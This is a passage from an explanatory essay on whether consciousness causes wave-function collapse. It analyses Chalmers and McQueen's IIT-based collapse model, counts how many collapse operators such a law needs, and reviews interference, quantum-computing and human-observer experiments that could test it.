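$$|0\rangle\,\frac{|0\rangle+|1\rangle}{\sqrt2} \;\rightarrow\; \frac{|0\rangle+|1\rangle}{\sqrt2}\,|0\rangle = \frac{|00\rangle+|10\rangle}{\sqrt2}.$$

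A is in an ordinary superposition of on and off, and B is off, so the two units are not entangled. If IIT 3.0 is right and its Q-shapes describe experiences, this is still a superposition of two experiences, and it should collapse under the Q-shape model but not under Okon and Sebastián's model.

Chalmers and McQueen also give an example in which only one of the two states is conscious. Each unit is now an AND gate, which turns on only if both of its inputs are on. Its inputs are its own last state and the other unit's. Suppose both units are off. If random noise replaces one connection, each gate still has at least one input that is off, so it stays off. The noise makes no difference, so Φ is zero. If both units are on, the same noise turns a gate off half the time, so Φ is above zero. The state $\alpha|00\rangle + \beta|11\rangle$ is then a superposition of an unconscious dyad and a minimally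 conscious one.

### From Q-shapes to a law of collapse

A Q-shape is a long list of numbers, and the model has one collapse operator for each number in the list. Let $q_\alpha(s)$ be the number at place $\alpha$ in the Q-shape of state $s$. The operator for that place is

$$\hat{Q}_\alpha = \sum_s q_\alpha(s)\,|s\rangle\langle s| ,$$

so its eigenvalue for each state is the number that the Q-shape of that state has there. In the dyad, for example, one of A's numbers is the probability that the next state is 01. It is ½ in the states where A is on and 0 in the states where A is off. (Chalmers and McQueen multiply each probability by the subsystem's weight, which for the dyad only changes the scale.)

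The sum covers only some of a system's quantum states. In quantum versions of IIT, density matrices replace probability distributions. Chalmers and McQueen call a Q-shape quasi-classical if its matrices have nonzero entries only on the diagonal, and so contain only ordinary probabilities. They assume that a state with a quasi-classical Q-shape is a definite experience and that every other state is a superposition of such states.

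Putting all these operators into Pearle's general equation for gradual collapse gives

$$d\psi_t = \Big[-i\hat{H}\,dt + \sqrt{\omega}\sum_\alpha\big(\hat{Q}_\alpha-\langle\hat{Q}_\alpha\rangle_t\big)dW_{\alpha,t} - \frac{\omega}{2}\sum_\alpha\big(\hat{Q}_\alpha-\langle\hat{Q}_\alpha\rangle_t\big)^2dt\Big]\psi_t ,$$

where $\langle\hat{Q}_\alpha\rangle_t$ is the average value of $\hat{Q}_\alpha$ at time $t$. The gambling game now has a separate coin, $dW_{\alpha,t}$, for every number in the Q-shape. If the coins are independent, the interference between states $s$ and $s'$ decays on average at the rate

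$$\frac{\omega}{2}\sum_\alpha\big(q_\alpha(s)-q_\alpha(s')\big)^2 .$$

The sum is the squared straight-line distance between the two Q-shapes, treated as points in a space with one dimension for each number. A superposition of very different experiences therefore collapses quickly, while a superposition of similar ones can last longer.

Chalmers and McQueen wanted the collapse rate to depend on a different distance, the earth mover's distance from IIT 3.0. This is the work needed to turn one Q-shape into the other if the weights are treated as heaps of earth. They try to incorporate it by correlating the coins, but don't give the details. It is hard to see how that would work, because a correlation between coins relates two operators, whereas the earth mover's distance relates two Q-shapes. Their printed formula for the distance also mistakenly multiplies the shift in each unit's distributions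 by the change in its weight. The weights never change in the dyad, so the formula gives a distance of zero between 10 and 00, and Schrödinger's dyad would not collapse. Moving the heaps as their text describes gives a distance of 1 between states that differ in one unit and 2 between states that differ in both.

### What the model assumes

The equation is precise, but Chalmers and McQueen assume a rule that doesn't exist yet, one for turning any physical object into a network of units so that IIT applies to it.

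They also assume a complete map from quantum states to Q-shapes, which the ordinary theory cannot supply because what a network does next may depend on both the positions and the momenta of its parts, and no quantum state has definite values of both. Albantakis, Prentner and Durham partly address this gap in *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism*, which extends $\varphi$ to subsystems of finite quantum systems such as logic gates. This provides a weight for each part of a small device, which is still far from a Q-shape for a brain.

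Even a complete map might pick out the wrong states. Chalmers and McQueen warn that the quasi-classical states may not be states in which matter has a definite arrangement. Someone could then have a fairly definite experience while their neurons remained in a superposition of firing and not firing. This would also undermine the decoherence-based answer to the Zeno worry.

The equation also covers only superpositions within a single network with a fixed number of units and fixed connections, which leaves out some of the most important cases. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, the 2023 paper that set out the theory's current version, links the loss of consciousness in early deep sleep to connections in the cortex that stop having any effect. If this is right, a sleeping brain has a different causal structure from a waking one, and the equation does not yet apply to a superposition of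 the two. It also does not apply to a pair of units in a superposition of being connected and disconnected, which Chalmers and McQueen suggest as a test of their model.

### Four points on a line

In 2026 McQueen and colleagues used the dyad to examine the model's central promise, that the speed of collapse matches the difference between the experiences. They add up the distances between corresponding distributions in two Q-shapes, on a scale where two distributions that differ in every entry are 1 apart. Switching one unit changes that unit's two distributions and leaves the other unit's alone, so the distances are:

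| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **00** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **01** | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| **10** | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **11** | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The simplest law would have a single collapse operator. It would give each of the four states one eigenvalue, a point on a line, and a superposition of two states would collapse faster the further apart their points were. For the speed to depend only on how different the experiences are, every pair at distance 2 in the table must have the same gap, and every pair at distance 4 the same larger gap. McQueen and colleagues prove that this is impossible.

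1. States 01 and 10 each differ from 00 in one unit, so their points must both lie one small gap away from the point for 00.
2. States 01 and 10 differ from each other in both units, so they cannot share a point. They must lie on opposite sides of 00, which puts 00 exactly halfway between them.
3. State 11 also differs from 01 in one unit and from 10 in one unit, so its point must be one small gap away from each. The only such place is the halfway point, where 00 already is.
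4. States 00 and 11 therefore have the same eigenvalue, and a superposition of them would never collapse. But they differ in both units, so they should have had the larger gap.

The argument depends only on the pattern in the table, so it still holds with different numbers or a different distance measure, as long as switching both units counts as a bigger difference than switching one.

McQueen and colleagues also look for the best compromise, requiring every gap to be at least as large as the distance in the table and then minimizing the sum of the eigenvalues. One solution gives 00, 01, 10 and 11 the eigenvalues 2, 0, 4 and 6. Five of the six gaps match the table, but the gap between 01 and 11 is 6 instead of 2. Because the collapse rate is proportional to the square of the gap, a superposition of 01 and 11 collapses nine times as fast as the other superpositions of similar experiences,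 and more than twice as fast as a superposition of the most different ones.

How serious this is depends on the model's purpose. A single operator can still keep very different experiences from staying in superposition for long, which gives observations definite results, but it also speeds up the collapse of some superpositions of similar experiences. In a brain the extra speed might do no harm, since decoherence is already so fast. The greater loss is philosophical, because the speed of collapse was supposed to reflect the experiences themselves, and with one operator it depends partly on an arbitrary choice among equally good sets of eigenvalues.

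The same impossibility arises for any theory on which experiences can vary in two independent ways, so it has little to do with IIT. Suppose someone sees either green or blue while hearing either a high or a low note. Those four experiences form the same pattern, with the colour in place of A and the note in place of B, so one operator cannot match their differences either.

### One operator for each unit

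Two operators are enough for the dyad. Let $\hat{n}_A$ have the eigenvalue 1 when A is on and 0 when A is off, let $\hat{n}_B$ do the same for B, and take $\sqrt2\,\hat{n}_A$ and $\sqrt2\,\hat{n}_B$ as the collapse operators. A superposition of two states that differ in one unit then loses its interference at the rate

$$\frac{\omega}{2}\left(\sqrt2\right)^2 = \frac{\omega}{2}\times 2 ,$$

and one of two states that differ in both units loses it at the rate $\frac{\omega}{2}\times(2+2)=\frac{\omega}{2}\times 4$. These are the 2 and the 4 in the table. The two operators commute, meaning that both can have definite values at once, so all four states of the dyad are stable.

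McQueen and colleagues state that the four Q-shapes are the corners of a tetrahedron and span three dimensions, which would call for three operators. Their own matrices imply otherwise. Adding the Q-shapes entry by entry gives

$$Q(00)+Q(11) = Q(01)+Q(10),$$

because each sum has ½ in every place. The midpoint between 00 and 11 is therefore also the midpoint between 01 and 10, so all four points lie in a plane. The straight-line distance is $\sqrt2$ between neighbouring corners and 2 between opposite ones, which makes the figure a square. The slip does not affect the impossibility proof, since a square no more fits on a line than a tetrahedron does. But it makes the dyad look more complicated than it is.

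### How many operators a general law needs

Chalmers and McQueen never relied on a single operator, so the proof does not refute their model. McQueen and colleagues' objection to such models is instead that a law with enough operators becomes unmanageable.

They count the operators for a system of $n$ units with $d$ possible states each. It has $2^n-1$ subsystems. Each subsystem has two distributions over the system's $d^n$ states, plus a weight, and every number gets its own operator. The total is

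$$(2^n-1)(2d^n+1).$$

An ordinary dyad needs $3\times 9=27$ operators, three units with three states each need $7\times 55=385$, and ten on-off units would need about 2.1 million. The total grows quickly because each added unit roughly doubles the number of subsystems and multiplies the length of every distribution by $d$. Quantum IIT replaces the $d^n$ probabilities with a density matrix of $d^{2n}$ entries, which raises the total for a dyad to $3\times 33=99$.

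These numbers correctly count the entries in a Q-shape, but a system needs far fewer operators. Chalmers and McQueen define the operators using only the quasi-classical states, whose density matrices are zero off the diagonal. Of the 99 operators for the quantum dyad, 72 correspond to off-diagonal entries, so they have eigenvalue zero for every state and have no effect. That leaves 27, the same number as for the ordinary dyad.

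The 27 operators also contain a lot of repetition, since each one depends only on whether A is on, depends only on whether B is on, or is the same for all four states. More generally, any $N$ points fit in a space of $N-1$ dimensions, just as two points fit on a line and three in a plane. Three three-state units have 27 states, so 26 operators can always replace the 385 without changing any prediction.

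McQueen and colleagues accept that a short list of operators can fit a particular system. They object that nothing singles the list out in advance and that it would have to change from one system to the next, while a law of nature should apply to every system without adjustment. That demand is reasonable, but "one operator for each number in the Q-shape" meets it, and is a single short rule however many operators it produces. Pearle's theory has infinitely many operators, one for the density of mass at each point in space, and few people would call it complicated for that reason.

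The stronger part of the objection is that the operators would depend on states the system is not in. Mass density depends only on where matter is now, whereas a Q-shape also depends on what each unit would do if its neighbours were in other states, because IIT defines causes and effects that way. The speed at which a superposition collapses would therefore depend on these unrealised possibilities. This is coherent, because a system's connections are physical facts too and already appear in the Schrödinger equation through $\hat{H}$. But it would make IIT's entire procedure, including its cuts and its noise, part of a fundamental law. Chalmers and McQueen consider the need for a complex theory of consciousness a fairly minor drawback, arguing that science needs one anyway. That seems too generous, because the theory science needs would describe consciousness and would not have to govern how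 electrons behave.

### The dyad under IIT 4.0

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, which presents the current version of the theory, replaces the Q-shape with a structure built from distinctions and relations. A distinction is a set of units that together fix the past and future state of some part of the system in a way that they could not if divided. A relation is an overlap in which the causes or effects that distinctions fix include the same unit in the same state. Each distinction and relation has a value of $\varphi$, and Φ is the sum of these values.

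In the dyad, A fixes the past and future states of B, and B does the same for A, which makes two distinctions. Each has a value of $\log_2(1/0.5)=1$ because it raises a probability from ½ to 1. There are also two relations, because the past and future that A fixes both concern B in the same state, and those that B fixes both concern A in the same state. Each relation also has a value of 1, so the four values add up to a Φ of 4.

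McQueen and colleagues conclude that the dyad has the same experience whether it is in 00, 01, 10 or 11. Schrödinger's dyad would then be in a superposition of two physical states but not of two experiences, so a collapse law based on experience would not collapse it.

The change from IIT 3.0 to 4.0 may matter less here than it seems. In IIT 4.0, a distinction also specifies the state of each unit, so A specifies B as on when A is on and as off when A is off. The structures are therefore the same only if one ignores which state is labeled "on". Ignoring the labels in IIT 3.0 also makes the Q-shapes of 10 and 00 the same, because swapping the labels of B's two states turns one into the other. McQueen and colleagues acknowledge that IIT 3.0 allows both readings, and that the collapse model depends on the one in which the labels matter.

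It is hard to defend counting differences in labeling as differences in experience, because an engineer's choice of which voltage to call "on" cannot affect what a circuit experiences. Kent's argument about mirror-image brain states supports the same conclusion. If that is right, the original Schrödinger's dyad was never a superposition of experiences. This objection does not apply to the dyad of AND gates, because in Chalmers and McQueen's calculation one of its states has a Φ of zero and the other does not, and renaming the states cannot change that.

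Larger networks do change their structure from state to state. The IIT 4.0 paper analyses a network of five on-off units with 23 distinctions and 13,740 relations. When one unit switches off, there are still 23 distinctions, but some of them fix different causes and effects, and there are fewer relations and a lower Φ. A collapse law would therefore have real differences between experiences to work on. McQueen and colleagues argue that it would need a separate operator for each independent relation, which for this network could mean more than 13,000. According to *Upper bounds for integrated information*, a system of $N$ units can have up to

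$$2^{\,2^N-1}-1$$

relations, because any set of units can form a distinction and any set of distinctions can form a relation. The limit is 7 for two units, 127 for three and about 2.1 billion for five.

In IIT 4.0, the distinctions determine the relations. A relation exists wherever the causes or effects of distinctions overlap, and a formula computes its value from the values of the distinctions involved. The 13,740 relations therefore cannot vary independently of the 23 distinctions. Five on-off units also have only 32 states, so that network would need at most 31 operators in any case.

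Wiring greatly affects these numbers, although McQueen and colleagues also say that the large ones do not come from unusually complicated wiring. The IIT 4.0 paper compares two networks of six units. In the first, the units form a ring and each copies its neighbour. Only single units form distinctions, there are few relations, and Φ is 7.65. The second is a lattice with varied connections, which has 27 distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations, and a Φ of 11,452. IIT's supporters think that the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness resemble the lattice. If they are right, a law of this kind would be extremely complicated for people, even though it would be simple for simple machines.

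### What an experimenter would see

The two operators that work for the dyad record whether A is on and whether B is on. Engineers who build quantum computers already know this kind of disturbance as dephasing, which happens when stray fields or other surroundings pick up information about each unit's state. For a dyad with fixed connections, the Q-shape model predicts the same loss of interference as a little extra dephasing in each unit, so measuring how quickly the interference fades would not show whether collapse or ordinary dephasing caused it.

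McQueen and colleagues raise this as a general problem. To distinguish collapse caused by consciousness from decoherence or gravitational collapse, physicists need to know how the rate should change with the system's structure. They expect the effect to be detectable only in fairly complex systems, where probably no computer could calculate the Q-shapes and the distances between them. They also speculate that, because these calculations are so difficult, experience and collapse may match only imperfectly in nature, as with a single operator. Experimenters then couldn't even rely on the rule that superpositions of more different experiences collapse faster.

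That speculation makes the model compatible with almost any result, but a small system offers a better way to tell the causes apart. The Q-shape depends on the connections. If A and B can no longer influence each other, Φ falls to zero and there is no experience left to collapse, even if the units are in exactly the same superposition as before. Ordinary dephasing would continue. If the model is right, interference should therefore last longer in two separate units than in the same two units joined in a loop, after allowing for any noise from the connections. The model does not predict how large the difference should be, because it leaves $\omega$ free.

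## What interference experiments and quantum computers can exclude

None of the collapse models specifies the overall rate of collapse, so experiments have to limit it. To test any property that supposedly resists superposition, experimenters put an isolated system into a superposition of two states of that property, wait, and look for interference between them. If they find interference, no collapse has happened yet in most runs, which rules out any model in which the property collapses much sooner. A lack of interference is less informative, because decoherence also removes it.

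Chalmers and McQueen distinguish fast-collapse models, in which large superpositions of conscious states are rare, from slow-collapse models, in which they are common. A superposition is large if it combines clearly different states, with substantial amplitudes, for a substantial time. They prefer fast collapse for human beings. Frequent large superpositions of human experiences would be hard to reconcile with introspection and would leave little reason to prefer the consciousness-collapse view to many worlds.

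### Records for matter and for qubits

When Chalmers and McQueen wrote in 2021, the largest objects known to interfere were molecules of about 2,000 atoms, from a 2019 experiment by Yaakov Fein and colleagues. Physicists in Vienna have since observed interference with clusters of sodium metal about 8 nanometres wide. *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats* (Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the clusters each had more than 7,000 atoms and a mass above 170,000 daltons (a hydrogen atom is about one dalton).

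The clusters fly at about 160 metres a second through three gratings of ultraviolet light, 0.983 metres apart. Each grating is a standing wave with dark lines every 133 nanometres. In the first grating, clusters that cross the bright parts lose an electron and are removed, so the remaining clusters have passed close to a dark line. This confinement makes each cluster's sideways momentum uncertain, and its wave spreads until it is more than ten times as wide as the cluster. The second grating shifts the phase of the wave by different amounts in different places. The wave then interferes with itself and forms bands at the third grating, which the experimenters slide sideways while counting the clusters that get through. The count rises and falls with a visibility of 0.10.

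Particles travelling in straight lines would also cast striped shadows, so bands alone would not prove interference. Pedalino and colleagues therefore varied the power of the middle laser, since quantum and classical physics predict different visibilities at each setting. The results fit the quantum prediction after the team multiplied both predictions by 0.78 to allow for imperfections. Clusters of 400,000 to a million daltons gave a much higher visibility, 0.66, but the two theories predict the same bands at those masses, so this was not evidence of interference.

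The University of Vienna's *Record in Quantum Macroscopicity* lists the sodium experiment as the current mass record, with a "macroscopicity" of 15.4 (the experiment's paper gives 15.5). A value of 15.4 means that an electron would have to stay in superposition for $10^{15.4}$ seconds, or about 80 million years, to test the Schrödinger equation as severely. Macroscopicity is only one way to measure size. Yadin and Fadel (2026), in *Macroscopic quantum coherence and entanglement in mechanical systems*, stress that physicists must define "macroscopic" before they can judge how far an experiment probes the limits of quantum mechanics. Interference of whole microparticles was still at the planning stage in September 2026, when *Proposal for matter-wave interferometry with a rare-earth-doped microparticle* (2026) appeared.

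Quantum computers set records of another kind. They are built from qubits, two-state units that can be in superpositions, and a common test is to prepare a Greenberger–Horne–Zeilinger (GHZ) state:

$$\frac{|00\ldots0\rangle + |11\ldots1\rangle}{\sqrt2} .$$

A GHZ state is a superposition of two terms, with every qubit 0 in one term and 1 in the other. According to *Cross-Platform Benchmarking of GHZ-State Generation in Quantum Processors via Cloud Services* (2026), experimenters have made GHZ states with trapped ions, superconducting circuits, atoms, photons and silicon. In *Big cats* (2025), IBM researchers reported a GHZ state of 120 superconducting qubits, 45 more than the previous record.

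Fidelity measures how close the real state comes to the ideal one. It is the average of two numbers: the share of runs in which all the qubits agree, and the contrast of the interference between the two terms, which is the many-qubit version of visibility. Without interference, the fidelity cannot exceed 0.5. *LYNX* (2026) reports a share of 0.71 and a contrast of 0.59 for 31 trapped ions, so the fidelity is 0.65. The LYNX team discarded no runs, which matters because a run that looks faulty might be one in which a collapse took place. IBM's state had a fidelity of 0.56 ± 0.03, according to Quantum Computing Report.

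### What the records rule out

Interference experiments most clearly rule out a simple form of panpsychism, the view that even very simple things are conscious. If an electron had an experience that depended on its position, and superpositions of such experiences collapsed quickly, electrons would never produce interference bands on a screen. Chalmers and McQueen conclude that ordinary interference experiments refute any theory in which position, mass or charge quickly collapses the wave function.

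The sodium experiment gives a rough figure for heavier objects. A cluster takes about 12.3 milliseconds to cross the apparatus. If collapse at a steady rate $\Gamma$ caused the whole shortfall in visibility, then

$$e^{-\Gamma \times 0.0123\ \text{s}} = 0.78, \qquad \Gamma \approx 20\ \text{per second} .$$

The true rate must be lower, since misalignment and vibration also blur the bands. Pedalino and colleagues make the same cautious assumption when they test collapse models, attributing every imperfection to collapse.

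Chalmers and McQueen take the 2019 result to suggest that the threshold for collapse is above 2,000 atoms. That follows if collapse acts on an object's position, but not if it acts on the object's experience. *On the Classical Limit of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) notes that the matter wave in such experiments is a function of a single position in space. The cluster is in a superposition of places, but its internal arrangement is the same in each. A person standing 133 nanometres further to the left would presumably have the same experience, and so would a conscious lump of sodium. The lump could therefore interfere with itself indefinitely without being in a superposition of experiences. In Kremnizer and Ranchin's model, position collapses at a speed that depends on how strongly an object's parts are correlated. The experiment does bear on this model, because the positions of atoms in a solid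 lump are very strongly correlated.

The internal states in a GHZ state differ as much as possible, but the qubits no longer need to influence each other once the computer has prepared it, so their Φ can be zero. Kremnizer and Ranchin's measure is 2 bits for a perfect GHZ state with any number of qubits, so by that measure 120 qubits are no more integrated than two.

### Looking for a small system with feedback

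A direct test of the IIT-based models requires a system whose parts influence each other and whose conscious states, if it has any, differ between the terms of the superposition. Very small systems might qualify, because the feedback dyad has a Φ above zero and, on one reading of IIT 3.0, a different Q-shape in each of its four states.

Scott Aaronson suggested the quantum Fredkin gate to Chalmers and McQueen. This gate swaps the states of two qubits, A and B, if a third qubit, the control, is on, and leaves them unchanged if it is off. A control in a superposition therefore puts A and B into a superposition of swapped and not swapped. Physicists built such a gate in 2016, and their results indicated that the superposition survived.

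Chalmers and McQueen do not count this as a refutation, because the gate has no feedback. A and B enter, swap once and leave, and no output returns as input. Under IIT, a network whose signals only travel forward typically has a Φ of zero. Chalmers and McQueen suggest testing the simplest exception, a layer of two units that both receive a signal from the same earlier unit and send signals to the same later unit. Such a layer can have a Φ above zero without any loop, and a quantum computer could produce one.

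Engineers usually create feedback in a quantum computer by measuring a qubit and using the result to decide what to do next. That is no help here, because the measurement destroys the superposition under test. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd described an alternative, coherent feedback, in which quantum systems act on each other with no measurement in between. Chalmers and McQueen take up his example of two trapped ions, a "system" ion $s$ and a "controller" ion $c$, which share a vibration $m$. Laser pulses carry out these steps:

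$$|\psi\rangle_s|0\rangle_m|\phi\rangle_c \rightarrow |{\downarrow}\rangle_s|\psi'\rangle_m|\phi\rangle_c \rightarrow |{\downarrow}\rangle_s|\phi'\rangle_m|\psi\rangle_c \rightarrow |\phi\rangle_s|0\rangle_m|\psi\rangle_c .$$

The first pulse moves the system ion's state into the vibration. The next exchanges the vibration's state with the controller's, and the last moves the controller's original state from the vibration into the system ion. The ions have now swapped states, and the vibration is back at its lowest energy. If the pulses were in a superposition of causing the swap and not causing it, the ions would end up in a superposition of their states before and after the swap. If those two states have different Q-shapes, the model predicts that the superposition will eventually collapse, even in perfect isolation.

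Chalmers and McQueen admit that someone could deny that the ions have the required Φ, because the vibration and the pulses help carry out the swap. Another problem is that one swap is not a loop, so the pulses would have to repeat. McQueen and colleagues avoid superposing the pulses. They argue that a gate is a transformation rather than a thing with states, so it makes no sense to put one into a superposition. In their circuit, the swap always happens, and its input is in a superposition.

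### Two photons in a loop

McQueen and colleagues propose building the circuit from two optical cables that cross without touching and then lead back to their own starting points. Each cable carries one photon, whose horizontal polarization stands for 0 and vertical for 1. At each step, the photons at places A and B trade places, so A and B swap states, as the units of a feedback dyad do.

Whether this is a dyad depends on what counts as a unit. If the units are the photons, the loop is not integrated, because each photon's polarization depends only on its own earlier polarization. If the units are the places A and B, the polarization at each place determines the polarization at the other one step later, so Φ is above zero.

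IIT treats Φ as an objective property, so the two descriptions cannot both be right. McQueen and colleagues appeal to the IIT 4.0 principle that "what exists is what exists the most". In IIT, this principle is used to choose between overlapping sets of units, and they extend it to choosing the units themselves. The places give the higher Φ, so under the extended principle they are the units.

This choice has some support in IIT, which defines causes by intervention. If somebody fed random light into A, the light at B would be random one step later. But the same reasoning would apply to two beads, one black and one white, that somebody pushes round a ring. The color at one place determines the color at the next, though the beads never affect each other. Counting places as units would make a great many trivial arrangements conscious. And if the photons did show interference, a defender of the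 collapse model could decide that the photons had been the units, so the loop is a poor test unless the model's defenders say beforehand what the units are.

Under IIT 4.0, counting the photons would not remove consciousness from the loop. The simplest conscious system in that version is a monad, a single unit whose next state depends only on its own present state. Each photon seems to fit this description, as does an idle qubit in a computer's memory. If a monad's two states were different experiences, every quantum memory would already be a test of the collapse law. But if the labels "on" and "off" make no difference, the two states are the same experience and there is nothing to collapse.

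Superconducting qubits and trapped ions would be better units because they exchange states through a physical coupling and stay in place, so defining a unit by object or by location gives the same result. These swaps are routine in quantum computers and already make quick collapse in such a pair implausible, unless the pair is not integrated because outside pulses drive the swap.

### How much a dyad could tell us

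Suppose that somebody builds an undisputed dyad, puts it into a superposition, and finds a visibility of 90% after one millisecond. Visibility falls as $e^{-\Gamma t}$, so the collapse rate can be at most

$$\Gamma = \frac{-\ln 0.9}{0.001\ \text{s}} \approx 105\ \text{per second} .$$

The view requires a person's superpositions of clearly different experiences to end within about a tenth of a second, a collapse rate of about 10 per second. This experiment would still allow the dyad to collapse at ten times that rate.

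The limit is even weaker than that comparison suggests. In the Q-shape model, the collapse rate grows with the square of the distance between the two experiences, and two human experiences may be much further apart than two states of a dyad. If they are a thousand times as far apart, a person collapses a million times as fast as a dyad. The table gives the dyad's rate, assuming a person's rate is 10 per second.

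| Distance between human experiences, relative to the dyad's | Dyad's collapse rate per second | Time for the dyad's visibility to fall to 37% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 seconds |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 28 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000000001 | 3,200 years |

Nobody knows which row is right. In the third, the imagined experiment is ten million times too insensitive.

Maintaining the superposition for longer would tighten the limit. Pedalino and colleagues mention single atoms that stayed in a superposition of places for more than a minute. If a dyad kept 90% visibility for a minute, its collapse rate could be no more than 0.0018 per second, which would rule out any ratio of distances below about 75. Experimenters could also entangle many dyads. With 60 of them, all 120 units could be on in one term and off in the other, and the interference would decay 120 times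 as fast as it does when a single unit differs. But if each unit also undergoes ordinary dephasing, the dephasing adds up in the same way, so the collapse would be no easier to distinguish from it.

This leaves a lot of room for a law under which dyads almost never collapse and people always do. Pearle's theory makes a similar distinction between atoms and chairs. Chalmers and McQueen describe a panpsychist version, in which superpositions of tiny experiences are common and large superpositions of human experience are rare. This version would have to explain how tiny experiences combine into a human one, a notorious problem for panpsychism, and it might give human consciousness less of a causal role.

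If a dyad shows interference for longer than expected, Chalmers and McQueen list several other ways to keep the claim that consciousness causes collapse. A believer could say that a system is conscious only if its Φ is above some threshold, change the definition of Φ so that dyads have none, or adopt another theory of consciousness. A threshold is reasonable in itself, since few people believe that two qubits are conscious. But if believers raise the threshold after every result, the experiments will never reach it.

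### Decoherence, heat and radiation

If the interference in a dyad faded early, the cause would most likely be ordinary decoherence. Naru News' *What is the double-slit experiment, and why do single electrons make stripes?* describes a 2004 experiment with molecules of 70 carbon atoms. When the experimenters heated the molecules until they glowed, the light carried away information about their paths, and the interference bands faded whether or not anybody was watching.

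That experiment also shows that one can identify a cause of fading by changing it and seeing whether the fading changes too. Experimenters with a dyad could vary the temperature, shielding and gas pressure, and estimate how much fading would remain without these disturbances. Any remaining fading could come from collapse or from a disturbance that nobody had thought of. They could test for gravitational collapse by changing the mass of the units while keeping their connections the same.

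Some kinds of collapse would also leave traces other than lost interference. The averaged collapse equation implies that a system's average energy changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\langle \hat H\rangle}{dt} = -\frac{\omega}{2}\left\langle[\hat A,[\hat A,\hat H]]\right\rangle .$$

For a free particle of mass $m$ whose position collapses, this equals $\omega\hbar^2/2m$, which is always positive. Narrowing the particle's position widens the spread of its momentum, so it speeds up on average. Matter should therefore warm slightly by itself, and charged particles should give off faint radiation as collapses jostle them. Chalmers and McQueen mention a proposal to look for the warming in the Kubacher Kristallhöhle, a German cave that stays at 9 °C year-round. When the surface is colder than the cave, it cannot supply the cave's heat, so the cave's temperature limits how much heat the rock could be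 producing.

Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, thinks experiments have left spontaneous-collapse theories like Pearle's so little room that it would seem slightly conspiratorial if the true parameter values lay in what remains. His argument does not directly apply to consciousness-collapse models, because the limits come from lifeless matter, where a law tied to consciousness might produce no collapses at all. The heating also depends on what collapses. In a dyad, the collapse operators correspond to whether each unit is on or off. If the units' energy depends only on that, the double bracket is zero and collapse produces no heat. The coupling that swaps the states would let collapse change the energy, but only by a tiny amount. A position-based model such as Kremnizer and Ranchin's would heat a brain, but a brain already gives off about 20 watts,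 and Chalmers and McQueen concede that finding a limit would be much harder in a brain than in a cave.

### Could a failed computation be evidence of consciousness?

According to McQueen and colleagues, the Q-shape model predicts that quantum computing will break down at some scale, because large enough computations would put different conscious states into superposition. Chalmers and McQueen themselves say it would be foolhardy to bet against ever larger superpositions. The hardware is improving. Hughes (2026) reports in *A new record in quantum error correction* that Quantinuum's Helios processor reached a failure rate of five in a million.

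A successful error-corrected quantum computation does not rule out occasional collapse. Error correction spreads the information in one qubit over several and repairs damage to any of them, whatever the cause. If collapse occasionally acted on single qubits as extra dephasing, the computer would repair that too, and the computation would still come out right. The log of repairs is more useful than the final answer because it records how often each kind of error occurred and where.

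A single failed computation would be no evidence of consciousness, because faulty hardware is a far more likely cause than new physics. A pattern of failures could be evidence, however. The Q-shape model predicts that errors rise when engineers join qubits in loops and fall when they cut the loops, with nothing else changed. If this happened in both ions and superconducting circuits, and the extra errors tracked differences in Q-shape calculated in advance, ordinary noise would be a poor explanation. Physicists would then have good reason to believe that integrated structure causes collapse.

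Even if experiments showed that collapse depends on feedback, they would not show that consciousness causes it. Chalmers and McQueen accept that if consciousness and its physical correlate always occur together, no experiment can show which of them triggers the collapse. They prefer consciousness on the philosophical ground that a fundamental law ought to involve a fundamental property, but that will only persuade people who already think consciousness is fundamental. A law about feedback, with no reference to experience, would fit the data equally well. The main argument for linking the pattern to consciousness would be that a theory of consciousness had predicted it when nothing else in physics gave any reason to expect it.

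## Experiments with human observers

People are the only systems that everyone agrees are conscious, so an experiment on a person avoids the argument about whether two qubits have any experience. Researchers have run such experiments since the 1970s, and some have reported effects. But most of these experiments could not have detected collapse even if consciousness causes it.

### Sensing whether someone has already looked

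In *Wave-packet reduction as a medium of communication* (1977), Hall and colleagues, including Kim and Shimony, connected two counting displays to one radioactive source. A "sender" at one display chose whether to look at it. A "receiver" watched the other display, which showed the same decays slightly later, and guessed whether the sender had looked. The experimenters reasoned that the sender's look would collapse the superposition of "decayed" and "not decayed", and that the receiver might feel the difference between a new quantum event and one that somebody had already seen. The receiver's guesses were right half the time, as expected by chance. Hall and colleagues concluded that this threw doubt on the consciousness-collapse view.

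It doesn't, because the view predicts the same result. Let $|a\rangle$ and $|b\rangle$ stand for a decay and no decay, and let $r$ be any response the receiver might have, such as a guess, a feeling or a brain wave. If the sender has looked and caused a collapse, the receiver meets a definite display, and the probability of the response is

$$p(r) = |\alpha|^2\,p(r|a) + |\beta|^2\,p(r|b) .$$

If the sender has not looked, the Schrödinger equation gives the same two terms plus an interference term. Decoherence has already removed the interference term, because a decay leaves an obvious mark on the counter, the cables and the air. Suppose the amplitudes are 0.6 for a decay and 0.8 for no decay, and the receiver guesses "already seen" in 70% of trials when the display shows a decay and in 20% when it doesn't. The overall rate of "already seen" guesses is $0.36\times0.7+0.64\times0.2=0.38$, whether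 or not the sender looked.

A positive result would therefore have required, besides collapse, that the receiver's nervous system respond to whether a state is superposed, which ordinary quantum mechanics rules out for any physical system. Such an ability would also allow faster-than-light signals. Kent points out that quantum theory can be consistently extended to allow measurements that reveal more about a state than the standard ones do, and gives a 10% chance that they exist, so a positive result was not strictly impossible. But someone can believe that consciousness causes collapse without believing in such measurements, and Hall's experiment only tested the two ideas together.

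### Brain responses to a delayed beep

In *Does Consciousness Collapse the Wave Function*, Bierman (2003) raised two other problems with the 1977 experiment. First, the delay between the displays was a few microseconds, far too short for the sender to become aware of anything before the receiver's display changed. Second, by the time the receiver made a conscious guess, the receiver's own consciousness would already have caused a collapse, leaving nothing to sense.

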